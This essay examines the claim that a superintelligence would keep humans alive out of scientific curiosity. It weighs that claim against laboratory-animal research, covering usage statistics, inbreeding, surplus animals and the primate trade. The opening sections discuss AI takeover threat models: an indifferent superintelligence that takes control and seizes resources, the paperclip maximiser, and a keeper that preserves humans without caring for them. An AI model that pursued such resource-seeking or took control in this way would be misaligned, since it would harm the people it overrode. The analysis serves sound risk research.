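# Laboratory animals as a model of beings kept for scientific interest

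## The claim that a superintelligence would keep humans to study them

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task, including science. Some people who expect one to be built, and doubt that humans could control it, hope it would keep humans alive to study them. Laboratory animals are the largest existing group of beings kept alive for what others can learn from them. People have bred them, experimented on them, written laws about them and, in some cases, stopped needing them, and this history offers a way to assess that hope.

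The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described such a mind as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the dangers of advanced AI and the proposed remedies, quotes this along with his list of examples, which includes scientific creativity. By this definition, a superintelligence would be a better scientist than any human, and so a better judge of what is worth studying and how to study it.

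### What its proponents have said

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratories developed a widely used type of neural network, came to the claim through his own research. Since 1990 he has worked on programs that invent their own experiments and earn a reward for solving problems they could not solve before, which he calls artificial curiosity. In *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for Scientific American, he extended the idea to machines that improve themselves far beyond human level. He wrote that most of them will turn to space, because the resources are there and the Earth's thin film of life receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, but that some will remain "fascinated with life, at least as long as they don't fully understand it".

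He was warmer in an interview that December, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said AIs in general would be "super interested in us and their origins" until they understood life and civilisation. In the long run they would care more about other AIs, move away and have little to do with humans. Asked whether humans could die out like the Neanderthals, he said no, because people are much smarter than frogs and there are lots of frogs. But he granted that people have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed.

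Elon Musk made the claim part of the purpose of his AI company, xAI. When he introduced the company in a live audio talk in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious" and seeks the truth. His reason, reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023), was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

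Musk's later versions of the claim compare humans to chimpanzees. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, he said that a curious AI would be willing to support humans to see what they turn into, according to a Chinese transcript, TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He also said that a superintelligence would probably not care much about people, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in their forest. Asked whether the universe might be a simulation, he reasoned that whoever runs simulations would stop the dull ones, so humans must be worth studying and should avoid becoming boring.

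In December 2026, Musk returned to the ape comparison on a podcast from the magazine Tablet. Another Chinese transcript, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), reports him saying that a superintelligence would see the wars and alliances of nations the way a field researcher sees fights between chimpanzee troops, taking notes as they attack each other and make up again. In the same conversation he wondered why no aliens have made contact. ifeng's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026) gives his guess that they may have passed the Earth as a boat passes an island of chimpanzees, looking briefly and moving on because there was nothing to discuss. Within an hour, he had used chimpanzees as an example both of animals worth studying and of animals worth only a glance. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he had used apes as a warning, pointing out that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed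 them into very small habitats, and that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left.

The claim that a superintelligence would keep humans need not rest on curiosity. In *Wanted: The AIs will need humans arguments* (2012), Sotala asked the users of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, for arguments that an AI that destroyed humans would lose something irreplaceable. He was gathering material for the survey, and he labelled this family of arguments "They Will Need Us". He set aside the economic argument that trading with humans would be more profitable for an AI than killing them, because he already had sources for it. One candidate was Samuel Butler's suggestion in 1863 that machines would need people in order to reproduce. Another user had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought of humans as a kind of backup because people would rebuild the machines if they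 all vanished.

One commenter argued that a superintelligence spreading through space may meet aliens, some of which may be dangerous. It would have no aliens to examine beforehand, so it would study its own origin, the one case it has of a planet that produced an intelligent species, which then produced machines. It would therefore preserve its history, run simulations of it, and keep humans because it needed them "as objects of study". The commenter meant this to cover even machines with no trace of human values, such as one whose only aim is to pile up gold atoms, but not every superintelligence, "or even 99% of those likely to be built".

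### Interest without care

Schmidhuber's curious machine would have a final interest in studying humans, meaning it would want the knowledge for its own sake. The commenter's gold-collector would have an instrumental interest, because it would want the knowledge to serve another goal. An astronomer who wants to know the age of a star but has no use for the answer has a final interest. A drug company that wants to know whether a compound damages the liver has an instrumental one.

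The distinction matters mostly for how the interest would end. The gold-collector would study humans for as long as it worried about aliens and had no easier way to predict what aliens would do. A machine built on Schmidhuber's plan is rewarded for solving problems it could not solve before, so a subject it fully understands yields no further reward. Schmidhuber's own sentence about fascination includes that limit. Musk's version looks harder to exhaust, because an AI that wants to see what humans become has to let them keep developing. In the LessWrong discussion, estimates of how long humans would stay informative ranged from a single generation to billions of years.

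Both kinds of interest are in knowledge, not in the welfare of whoever supplies it. A researcher can find an animal fascinating and still kill it to examine its brain. A human would be safe with a mind that is merely interested only if satisfying that interest required a living human. To be treated well, the human would also need either a keeper who cares or a study that works only on subjects in good condition.

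The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason given for doubting that a superintelligence would come to care about humans just because it is intelligent. It holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can pursue almost any goal. A planner takes its goal as given and looks for ways to reach it. A better planner finds better ways, but nothing in that search replaces the goal with a kinder one. Understanding others does not necessarily make a mind kinder either. Someone who understands how a mouse feels pain can use that knowledge to spare the mouse or to design a better test of a painkiller.

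Internalism, an opposing view in moral philosophy, holds that nobody can truly recognise that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If that holds for machines, a superintelligence that discovered moral truths would be at least somewhat motivated to act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a prominent defender of the orthogonality thesis, includes in that thesis the claim that internalism is false. He once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step he rejected in the argument that AI is dangerous. Caplan (2016) found much of the wording too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

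A superintelligence that was merely indifferent to humans would still put them at risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an argument by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that gaining resources and staying in existence will usually help an agent, whatever its goal. A powerful machine with almost any goal would therefore tend to gather matter and energy, and humans are made of matter and live on a planet full of it. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no hostility towards people, but leaving them alive would mean giving up the paperclips it could make out of them.

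Schmidhuber does not assume friendly goals either. In an email exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he called attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "doomed". He expected that once someone published a workable recipe for self-improving machines, many users would give them many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones.

Anyone who accepts all this and still hopes to survive has to find something that an uncaring machine would gain from living humans. *Message to Any Future AI*, an article meant partly for machines to read, tries to persuade a paperclip maximiser that preserving human lives is in its own interest. The claim about study is a similar attempt, which holds that a machine would keep humans alive out of curiosity or need. If this is true, humanity has some protection even where every attempt to give machines good values has failed.

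### Four outcomes

"It would keep us to study us" can describe very different futures. At least four outcomes need separate answers:

1. The species survives. Some humans go on living somewhere, in whatever number.
2. Present individuals survive. The people alive when the superintelligence takes control are among those it keeps.
3. Only records or simulations survive. The superintelligence keeps genomes, brain scans, libraries or running copies of human minds, and no living bodies.
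4. Those it keeps live well.

A species can survive the death of nearly all its members if a few of them breed. A reader who takes comfort from the claim is probably thinking about family and friends, and a small surviving colony would be a poor substitute for them. The colony could also last a long time without any of its members living long. A strain of laboratory mice can outlast the scientist who founded it, although no mouse in it lives more than a few years.

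Schmidhuber's comparison with frogs applies only to the species, since the large number of frogs does not protect an individual frog whose pond is being drained. Musk's "humanity" could mean the species, its civilisation or the people now alive, and his 2026 remarks do not make clear which. He says a curious AI would prefer a multiplanetary future, which implies a great many humans, but the comparison with forest chimpanzees implies only as many as the forest holds, which he said in the Axios interview is a small number.

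The commenter's argument about aliens starts from the premises that a superintelligence would preserve its history and run simulations of it, then concludes that humans are likely to be preserved, which is a different outcome. A simulated human might be as good as a living one for science, or even morally, but that is a further and disputed claim. Another participant in the 2012 discussion thought that storing much of humanity would take few resources by the standards of the solar system, and added that detailed scans and blueprints might be enough, though the difference would matter greatly to the person scanned.

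Proponents have least to offer on how the surviving humans would live. Musk told the Tablet podcast that the future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after humans and help them to flourish. But those machines help humans because they are friendly, not because they are curious. Musk's note-taking observer, by contrast, watches the chimpanzees fight and does not step in. Shin, reporting the 2023 talk, was reminded of a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer has destroyed humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Humans survive in that story, but their survival is not a good outcome. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that an outcome is not good just because the AI needs humans.

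### Why laboratory animals

Most comparisons in this debate use animals that nobody keeps for science. Frogs in ponds and chimpanzees in forests live where people have not yet found another use for the land or have decided to protect them, which has little to do with research. People keep farm animals and pets for other reasons. Laboratory animals are a better model of what scientific interest does for the beings who attract it, because that interest is the reason they exist. Chimpanzees have also been kept in laboratories, and what happened to them when researchers no longer wanted them is a better guide than the lives of chimpanzees in forests.

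Animal laboratories resemble, in several ways, a future in which a superintelligence keeps humans to study them. Researchers are far more capable than their animals, and they decide which animals are born, what happens to each one and when it dies. Sometimes they seek knowledge for its own sake, as in much basic biology, and sometimes for a practical purpose, as in drug testing. Animal research also has a long, well-documented history, which shows how many animals researchers need to pursue an interest and what happens when a cheaper method becomes available.

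Laboratory animals are still only one case, with one kind of keeper, and the differences between that case and a superintelligence studying humans do not all support the same conclusion. Human scientists are mammals who can feel for other mammals, and they answer to laws, funders and a public that dislikes cruelty. A superintelligence might have none of these restraints, or might have better ones. Scientists need living mice because they cannot yet simulate a whole mouse, whereas a superintelligence might be able to replace its subjects with simulations much sooner. But humans can speak, report on their own minds and argue with whoever is studying them, which could make them more valuable as subjects and perhaps harder to mistreat.

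The reason for the study may also differ. Researchers study many laboratory animals to learn about another species, usually humans, whereas Schmidhuber and Musk imagine humans as interesting in themselves. The machine concerned about aliens would be closer to the laboratory case, because it would study humans to learn about aliens.

Breeders produce most laboratory animals to order, so an animal that no one wants to study need never be born. A superintelligence, by contrast, would start with more than eight billion people already alive, however many it wanted to study.

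## Which animals are used in research, and what they are studied for

Laboratories in the European Union and Norway used 7.97 million animals for the first time in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). That is about 10% fewer than in 2018. Some animals go through more than one experiment, and repeat uses bring the total to 8.08 million. Seven kinds of animal make up 88% of the first uses:

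| Animal | First uses in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 3,560,004 | 45% |
| Salmon, trout and their relatives | 1,470,307 | 18% |
| Rats | 576,826 | 7% |
| Sea bass | 389,438 | 5% |
| Zebrafish | 349,194 | 4% |
| Rabbits | 349,055 | 4% |
| Chickens | 331,355 | 4% |

Dogs, cats and primates together come to less than 0.2%.

Britain counts procedures instead of animals. In European and British law, a procedure is a scientific use of an animal that may hurt it at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) gives 2.54 million procedures, the lowest number under the present law, which dates from 1986. Of these, 48% were the breeding of genetically altered animals, whose genes have mutated or been changed, rather than experiments. The European total of 7.97 million excludes that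 kind of breeding, so the comparable British figure is the 1.32 million experimental procedures, 91% of which used mice, fish, birds or rats. Neither the European nor the British figure includes surplus animals, which breeders produce for science and kill without using them in a procedure.

### The uncounted American mice

Nobody knows how many animals American laboratories use. The Department of Agriculture counts only species covered by the Animal Welfare Act, which excludes rats and mice bred for research. The *Annual Report Summary* (2026) from the department's inspection service, APHIS, lists 751,355 covered animals for 2025, including 121,381 that laboratories held but did not use. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asks about mice and rats only in laboratories that receive federal money, and it accepts a count of cages instead of animals.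 AAALAC International, a private accrediting body, collects figures from laboratories that seek its approval but keeps them confidential.

In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (2021), Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian, tried to calculate the missing total. He asked the 30 institutions with the most NIH funding for the rodent numbers they had given AAALAC. Sixteen supplied them, eleven in response to public records requests. Those sixteen had used 5.56 million mice and rats and 39,024 covered mammals in a year, or about 142 rodents for each covered mammal. Institutions nationwide had reported 780,070 covered animals for 2017–18. Applying the same ratio gives roughly 111 million mice and rats a year.

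Speaking of Research, an advocacy group that supports animal experiments, published *#FactCheckNeeded* in reply the same day. In it, Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021) objected that sixteen universities make up less than 2% of the registered institutions and use about 5% of the covered animals. Carbone had no data from companies, although seven private facilities account for more than a quarter of covered animals. A firm that makes veterinary medicines might use many guinea pigs and comparatively few mice. The National Association for Biomedical Research, an industry body, called Carbone's figure a huge overestimate, according to EARA's *US rodent numbers row*.

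The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the rodents' share, because covered mammals are such a small remainder. If rodents are 99.6% of laboratory mammals instead of 99.3%, the estimate rises from 111 million to 195 million. For the lowest rodent share among his sixteen institutions, 97.3%, Carbone gives 21 million, though his own method yields about 28 million. The higher figure is within the range of 25 to 30 million that Donnelly (2025), in *Animals Used in Research*, a veterinary reference article, attributes to oversight and animal welfare organisations. Carbone acknowledges that his count may include breeding animals and surplus animals that were never used in an experiment. He also thinks some institutions report too few, because they multiply their cages by three when one cage may house ten mice over a year.

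His best argument against much lower figures is that they fit poorly with the data from his sixteen institutions. Applying the German ratio of rodents to other mammals would bring the American total down to about 11 million. Those institutions would then have used half of the country's mice and rats but only 5% of its other mammals, which is hard to believe. He also told Salon that his critics need some way to get from the covered species to the uncovered ones too (Rozsa, 2021). The true number is probably in the tens of millions at least. Even at 25 million, mice and rats would be about 97% of the mammals in American laboratories.

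### What the research is about

Scientists keep few laboratory animals out of interest in the animals themselves. About 71% of European uses of animals in 2023 were for research. The European Commission classifies 64.4% of these research uses as concerning human biology and disease, 34.4% as concerning animals, and the rest as concerning neither. Mice accounted for 81% of the uses in human-centred research, and fish for 82% of those in animal-centred research.

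The human share can include research that wasn't motivated by an interest in humans, because it is what was left after the Commission removed the categories it considered to be about animals or something else. Basic research on hearing, for example, counts as human-centred even when a biologist studies the ears of mice purely out of interest in mice.

The animal share needs at least as much care to interpret. Animal diseases account for 613,337 uses, nutrition for 550,713 and welfare for 542,126. A good part of this work presumably serves fish farming, because the figures include so many salmon, trout and sea bass. Researchers who study what to feed salmon may be learning about salmon, but their interest is instrumental, since the work is usually done because somebody wants to sell the fish.

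The category closest to curiosity about animals is behaviour and animal biology, with 270,037 uses, or 3.3% of all uses and 4.7% of those for research. This is a rough measure of such curiosity, since some studies of animal behaviour are about human behaviour, and some studies motivated by curiosity about animals are counted in other categories. The figure was 988,510 in 2018, but the reporting categories have changed since, so some of the fall may be due to relabelling.

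In many other uses, the animal serves as equipment for testing or production and is not itself of scientific interest. European laboratories used animals 454,749 times to check the potency of batches of vaccines and similar products. Another 424,291 uses, mostly of rabbits, were for routine production of antibodies, blood products and the like. British laboratories carried out 12,101 procedures on horses in 2025, though only 100 of the horses were new to research, and the main regulatory use was to supply blood products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes how laboratories once used rabbits, and later frogs, as pregnancy tests because the animals' bodies respond to human hormones.

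How an animal is used in research depends heavily on its species. In Britain, 70% of experimental procedures on mice are for basic research, whereas 64% of those on rats are tests that regulators require, mostly for safety. Researchers use birds mainly for applied research, especially on animal diseases.

### How a species becomes a standard stand-in

Biologists call an animal that stands in for another species a model. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, the philosophers of biology Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish a model's "representational target", the phenomenon under study, from its "representational scope", the range of species to which researchers expect the results to apply. The scope may be humans alone, all mammals or every living thing. In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs, which are simpler than those of mammals but have a comparable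 basic structure. His target was how lungs work, and his scope included mammals.

Researchers draw inferences about mammals from frogs on the basis of common descent. Related species share genes and patterns of development, so what is true of one may well be true of another. But it may not be, and Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) stress in *Model Organisms* that each such inference needs its own evidence.

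Researchers choose animals for convenience as well as for their likeness to humans. In 1929 the physiologist August Krogh observed that for a large number of problems there is some animal on which they can most conveniently be studied. Guinea pigs, unlike pigeons, develop a disease like scurvy on certain diets, which made them useful in the discovery of vitamin C. But they breed slowly, with pregnancies of 59 to 72 days and only two to five young in a litter. Mice and rats, which breed faster, had largely replaced them by the middle of the twentieth century, as genetics grew in importance.

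Mice are small, docile, cheap, fertile and short-lived. Their genetics are well known, and researchers can alter them fairly easily to produce mice with versions of human inherited diseases. Rats share many of these advantages, and their larger size makes surgery easier. They are also the usual choice when a bigger brain helps.

Zebrafish are only distantly related to humans, but their practical advantages can outweigh this. Their embryos are transparent, so researchers can watch organs form, and laboratories can mutate and photograph the fish in large numbers with automated equipment. In Europe, first uses of zebrafish rose by 35% between 2018 and 2023, while those of mice fell by 19%. About 58% of zebrafish uses involved genetically altered fish, compared with 43% for mice. European laboratories used about 80 zebrafish for every primate, although monkeys are much more closely related to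 humans.

Once a species is established in research, it becomes harder to avoid because researchers build databases about it, breeding centres distribute it, and new scientists train on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an internal NIH study in which grant applications that used the standard species succeeded more often than applications in general. It also cites the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who lists existing knowledge about a species among the main reasons for choosing it. Schmidhuber's curious machine would stop exploring a subject once it understood it, but researchers keep using a well-understood species because it is a better stand-in for studying something they do not understand.

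A few species receive most of researchers' attention. By 2007 the NIH's official list of model organisms had thirteen entries, several of them not animals, though Earth has perhaps nine million species. A survey described in The Transmitter's *Mouse monopoly* found that 45% of neuroscience papers from 2000 to 2004 used rodents and 30% used humans, while invertebrates, which make up most of the animal kingdom, appeared in 8%.

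Evidence is mixed on critics' complaint that the favoured species are crowding out the rest. One analysis of 817,239 publications found that the standard species' share of use fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. In the journal *Genetics* their share rose, and by 2010 only a quarter of articles used other species, though those articles contained three quarters of the journal's biodiversity. Scientists still study unusual animals, but each of those species gets very little of the research.

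### Why animals take the place of humans

Even if most of this research is about humans, researchers have practical and moral reasons to use mice instead of human subjects. A mouse matures quickly, and a researcher can decide what it eats, which mice it mates with and which genes it carries. The best-known statement of the moral reasons is the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 in their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners.

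The code first requires the voluntary consent of any human subject. Its third principle requires researchers to base the design of a human experiment on the results of earlier animal experiments and on knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify the experiment. Bailoo and colleagues cite the code, and later ones such as the Declaration of Helsinki, as evidence of a long-standing international agreement that human subjects take priority over animals.

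That is a reason to protect humans, but it does not make mice a better source of evidence about humans than humans themselves. Researchers who want to know what a drug does to people eventually have to give it to some. A superintelligence that was curious about human biology and recognised nothing like the Nuremberg Code would have no moral reason to start with mice. It might still use them because mouse studies take less time and fewer resources, but it could also go straight to people.

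### Stand-ins and objects of study

The philosopher Mary Morgan, whom Ankeny and Leonelli discuss, says that a laboratory mouse is representative *of* mice and may be representative *for* humans. Most laboratory mice are kept because they may be representative for humans, and researchers alter them to suit that purpose. Breeding programmes remove much of the natural variation between mice so that experiments give clearer results. Some researchers put human cells or tissues into mice with weakened immune systems, because a partly human mouse is a better guide to human disease. Many of these changes would make the mice less useful to someone interested in mice for their own sake.

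Scientists also study animals that are poor models for human patients. The 2025 APHIS list includes 10,558 American goldfinches, 2,189 walruses and 15 polar bears. The agency does not record what the research was for, but laboratories do not breed thousands of walruses, so most of these were presumably field studies, in which researchers observe or briefly catch wild animals and leave them where they live. If so, scientists often do not keep the animals they study for their own sake, and those animals' survival depends on what else happens to their habitat.

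An animal studied for its own sake is harder to replace than one used as a stand-in for another species. Researchers who want to understand walruses can't switch to mice to save money, although good enough records might one day replace live walruses. Humans would also be hard to replace for a superintelligence that was interested in humans themselves. If it studied them only to predict aliens, it would have reason to switch to any species that resembled aliens more closely, or to alter its humans to make them more like aliens.

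## How laboratory animals are bred, and why many are never used

Researchers who need a stand-in for humans usually breed an animal to suit the experiment, and inbreeding is the oldest way of doing so. An inbred strain comes from at least 20 consecutive generations of brother-sister mating. *Nomenclature of Inbred Mice*, a guide from the Jackson Laboratory, a large American supplier of research mice, also allows matings between parents and offspring. Apart from sex differences, the members of such a strain are almost genetically identical.

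### How inbreeding removes variation

A mouse has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. If a gene has two versions, A and a, and a breeder crosses an AA mouse with an aa mouse, all their pups are Aa. When two of those pups mate, on average a quarter of their own pups are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa.

The breeder now picks a brother and a sister from this last generation as the next parents. The chance that both have two copies of A is 1/4 times 1/4, or 1 in 16, and the chance that both have two copies of a is the same. So for about one gene in eight, the pair carry only one version between them, and the line permanently loses the other because their descendants cannot inherit it.

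Each later generation loses some of the remaining variation in the same way. *Mouse Crosses and Standard Strains*, a chapter of an online textbook from Mouse Genome Informatics, reports that among the genes that differed at the start, the share at which a mouse still carries two different versions falls by 19.1% per generation. The first few generations do not follow this rate exactly. The share is 1.3% after 20 generations and 0.02% after 40. The classical strains, which breeders developed in the early twentieth century from mice sold as pets, have all passed 60 generations, and by then new mutations are practically the only source of difference.

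Mice can produce 20 generations in five or six years. Humans would need about 500 years, so a superintelligence that wanted identical human subjects would do better to clone them.

A wild mammal typically carries about ten harmful gene versions that have little effect as long as the other copy of the gene is normal, but inbreeding produces animals with two harmful copies of the same gene. Between the second and eighth generations of inbreeding, so many mice are sickly or sterile that the first mouse geneticists thought an inbred strain was impossible even in theory. Breeders succeeded by starting many separate lines, letting most fail, and continuing with the few that bred best, which had mostly lost the harmful versions.

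### Why researchers want identical animals

An experiment usually compares treated animals with untreated ones. If the animals differ genetically, their genes may cause some of the difference in the results, and the researcher needs more animals to distinguish this from the effect of the treatment. Using an inbred strain almost eliminates this problem. The strain also stays nearly the same over time and between suppliers, so a laboratory can compare its results with those another laboratory obtained ten years ago.

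The inbreeding that makes mice uniform also harms their health. Mouse Genome Informatics lists lower body weight, shorter lives, smaller litters and less resistance to disease among the effects of a completely inbred genome. Researchers can avoid most of these effects by crossing two inbred strains. The pups are genetically alike and live longer than either parent strain, but they can't be used to continue the line because their own pups all differ genetically. Many laboratories instead buy large numbers of outbred mice, mainly because they are cheaper. These mice, whose breeders avoid mating close relatives, are healthy and fertile but genetically undefined.

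Inbred mice also differ genetically from their wild relatives. The classical strains mix two or more subspecies of house mouse, and according to the same chapter they "do not actually represent any animal that exists in nature". Their combinations of genes never occurred in the wild, which could mislead anyone studying a trait that depends on many genes. Some researchers have therefore founded new strains from pairs of mice caught in a single wild population.

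This matters to anyone who hopes that study would preserve humanity, because a keeper could maintain a line of humans for thousands of years and end up with people unlike any alive today.

### Lines with altered genes

Researchers make most new strains by deliberately altering the genes of old ones. They delete a gene to see what goes wrong without it, insert a gene from another species, or cause mutations at random and keep the interesting animals. They then commonly cross the altered mice with an ordinary inbred strain for about ten generations, so that the altered gene is nearly the only difference between the altered mice and normal ones. *Group size planning for breedings of gene-modified mice and other organisms* (Milchevskaya, Bugnon and colleagues, 2023) cites 64,000 entries for mouse lines in the main public database.

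Some of these lines are bred to fall ill so that researchers can study how a human disease progresses or test a treatment. *What Can Laboratory Animal Facility Managers Do to Improve the Welfare* notes that in the European Union, breeding mice that may suffer from their altered genes counts as an experiment in itself and needs authorisation.

Some mutations kill or sterilise any mouse that has two copies. To keep such a line going, breeders must in every generation choose parents with one copy. Each generation includes both normal and altered mice, which gives researchers a comparison group but also produces many animals that researchers don't need.

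### The arithmetic of surplus

Suppose an experiment needs 20 male mice with two altered copies of each of two genes, and both parents carry one altered and one normal copy of each. A pup has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two altered copies of the first gene. If the two genes lie on different chromosomes, it has the same, independent chance for the second. Half of all pups are male, so 1 in 32 pups will be suitable (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2), and producing 20 suitable males will take about 640 births.

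The figure of 640 births is an average. With exactly that many, the breeder would get fewer than 20 suitable males almost half the time, and would need about 830 births to be 90% sure of having enough. Litters also vary in size, and some pairs produce no litter. At seven pups per litter, and with 70% of pairs fertile, 640 pups would take about 130 pairs. Milchevskaya and colleagues found that planners who rely on averages badly underestimate the number of matings they need. A second round of breeding cannot always make up a shortfall, because the pups from the first round may by then be too old to compare with those from the second.

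Of the other 620 pups, about 20 males will have normal copies of both genes and can serve as the comparison group, and a few animals can become the next parents. Laboratories usually kill the rest, partly because laws on gene technology forbid the use of altered animals outside science.

A researcher who accepts both sexes halves the number of births to 320. If both parents already have two altered copies of each gene, every pup has them too, and 40 births supply the 20 males. But such parents must be healthy enough to breed, and the whole colony has whatever condition the genes cause. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) therefore points out that using parents with one altered copy can be better for welfare, although it produces normal offspring. In such cases, breeding fewer sick animals means breeding more surplus ones.

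Besides animals with unwanted genes, the surplus includes animals of the wrong sex or age and animals that breeders keep in stock in case somebody orders them (Wewetzer, Wagenknecht and colleagues, 2023, *The fate of surplus laboratory animals*). Many scientists prefer males because they believe females vary too much, so the females born alongside them go unused. Short grants and journal deadlines also encourage large stocks. When a reviewer asks for another experiment before publication, the researcher may have no time to breed mice for it and has to buy existing ones. *Zootechnical data analysis in a breeding animal facility* examined five years of one facility's records and found that for every inbred mouse staff discarded at the end of an experiment, they discarded almost three as unused or overproduced.

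A surplus mouse may differ by one gene from a sibling that the researcher wanted. A superintelligence that selected human subjects as narrowly would have a use for some people but not for their siblings.

### How many animals die unused

Every five years, European countries have to count their surplus animals. The total for the EU and Norway in 2022 was 9,572,759. Laboratories there used 8,385,397 animals for the first time in the same year, so unused animals outnumbered used ones by about 14%. The balance differs greatly between species:

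| Animal | Used for the first time, 2022 | Bred and killed unused, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 4,010,766 | 7,686,858 |
| Zebrafish | 362,449 | 682,753 |
| Rats | 625,777 | 496,799 |
| Rabbits | 372,239 | 66,704 |
| Salmon, trout and their relatives | 1,289,139 | 52,370 |
| Dogs | 8,709 | 304 |
| Long-tailed macaques | 4,950 | 161 |
| All species | 8,385,397 | 9,572,759 |

Nearly two mice died unused for every mouse that went into an experiment. Laboratories genetically alter mice and zebrafish more often than any other species, and both are also cheap to overproduce. The European figure for macaques is less reassuring than it looks because it excludes the surplus from breeders in Asia and Africa, who supply nearly all of those monkeys.

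The number used excludes 852,145 animals that laboratories used in procedures to create or maintain altered lines. Hobson (2024), in *EU-wide animal research statistics, 2022*, calculates that with these included, European research accounted for 18.8 million animals in 2022, just over half of them in the unused group.

"Unused" is too strong a word for some of these animals. The count includes parents that had reached the end of their breeding lives and animals that fell ill before anyone could use them. Laboratories took organs or tissue from 1,658,664, about 17%. The other 7.9 million were in no experiment and supplied no tissue, though some had produced offspring that were used in experiments.

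The total has hardly changed since 2017, excluding Britain, which has since left the EU, and Norway, which has since joined the count. But surplus from maintaining established genetically altered lines rose by 42%, from 4.13 to 5.88 million, while surplus among ordinary animals fell by 29%, from 4.94 to 3.49 million. More complicated breeding is a likely reason for the rise, since every extra altered gene reduces the share of suitable pups.

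Changes in reporting may also account for part of it. The European Commission says that countries have interpreted the rules differently in the past. Where a genetically altered animal is counted also depends on how a technician takes the sample for its genetic test. If the method is painful enough to count as a procedure, the animal goes into the annual statistics. If the technician uses the scrap of ear left over from marking the animal, and nobody uses the animal afterwards, it goes into the surplus count. A switch to gentler sampling would therefore raise the surplus count even if no more animals were born.

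### Germany's count and its dispute over killing

Germany publishes a count of its surplus laboratory animals every year. *Factsheet Bundesländer 2024* (2026), from Tierversuche verstehen, an information service with close ties to German research organisations, puts the latest count, for 2024, at 1,109,100. *Less than two million laboratory animals for the first time*, an announcement from BfR, the federal institute that compiles the figures, reports that the surplus was 19% lower than in 2023 and that 1.33 million animals were used in experiments. Germany counts animals killed for cells or tissue separately, and LMU's *Statistics on animal testing in Germany* puts these at 626,538.

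The surplus had been 2.55 million in 2021, so it fell by more than half in three years. The number of animals that laboratories used or killed for tissue fell much less, from about 2.5 million to 1.95 million. BfR's *Sinkende Versuchstierzahlen in Deutschland* (2026) concludes that the decline in use very probably has several causes. The law may partly explain why the surplus fell more steeply.

German law forbids killing an animal without "reasonable cause" but does not define the phrase. In 2019 a federal court ruled that economic reasons alone do not justify killing male chicks, which the egg industry had always killed because they lay no eggs. Campaigners saw that surplus laboratory mice were in a similar position and filed criminal complaints against 15 animal facilities. A conviction can bring up to three years in prison. According to BfR's *Protection of laboratory animals*, a facility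 has reasonable cause only after it has exhausted every alternative, which may include finding the animals private homes or continuing to keep them.

Some German facilities have opened what they call retirement homes for mice, where surplus animals can live until they die naturally. Wewetzer and colleagues, who work at the BfR, warn that keeping every surplus animal would take so much money and space that it would hold back research. They would prefer laboratories to produce fewer. Breeders can plan matings better, use both sexes, share animals and freeze the lines they don't currently need. Gene editing can also make a litter all male or all female by causing embryos of the unwanted sex to die in the womb. According to *Federal government plans separate law for animal experiments*, by Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a group of doctors opposed to animal testing, a planned law could remove the offence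 for surplus animals.

### Monkeys from the wild

Mouse breeders no longer depend on wild mice, so demand for laboratory mice does not reduce the wild population. Monkeys mature slowly and usually have one infant at a time, so their supply is much harder to increase quickly. In 2023, European laboratories used 4,392 primates that had not been used before. Of these, 3,826 (87%) were long-tailed macaques, also known as cynomolgus monkeys, and 51 of those macaques were born in the EU.

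Since November 2022, European law has generally allowed laboratories to use only primates whose parents were born in captivity, or primates from colonies that no longer take in wild animals. The aim is to end capture, which is highly stressful and often injures the monkeys. The change is incomplete. According to the European Commission, 98% of the Asian-born primates used in 2023 were at least second-generation captives, but just over half of the African-born ones were only first-generation. One monkey used that year had come from the wild in 1996 and was part of a long French study of whether transfusions can spread prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease.

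The label "captive-bred" is not always true either. China, long the largest supplier of research monkeys, banned exports of long-tailed macaques in early 2020, just as companies needed them to test Covid-19 vaccines. Cambodia's exports then rose by 99% in a year. Mongabay's *IUCN upholds long-tailed macaques' endangered status after complaint* (2025) describes reports that Cambodian farms could not have bred nearly that many and were passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred. Poachers earned up to $200 for a monkey, while farms sold macaques for tens of thousands of dollars each. American prosecutors charged Cambodian officials in 2022, but the one who stood trial was acquitted, and Cambodia's government has largely denied the practice. At the time of his arrest, Cambodian macaques made up an estimated 60% of the roughly 30,000 primates that the American biomedical industry imported each year.

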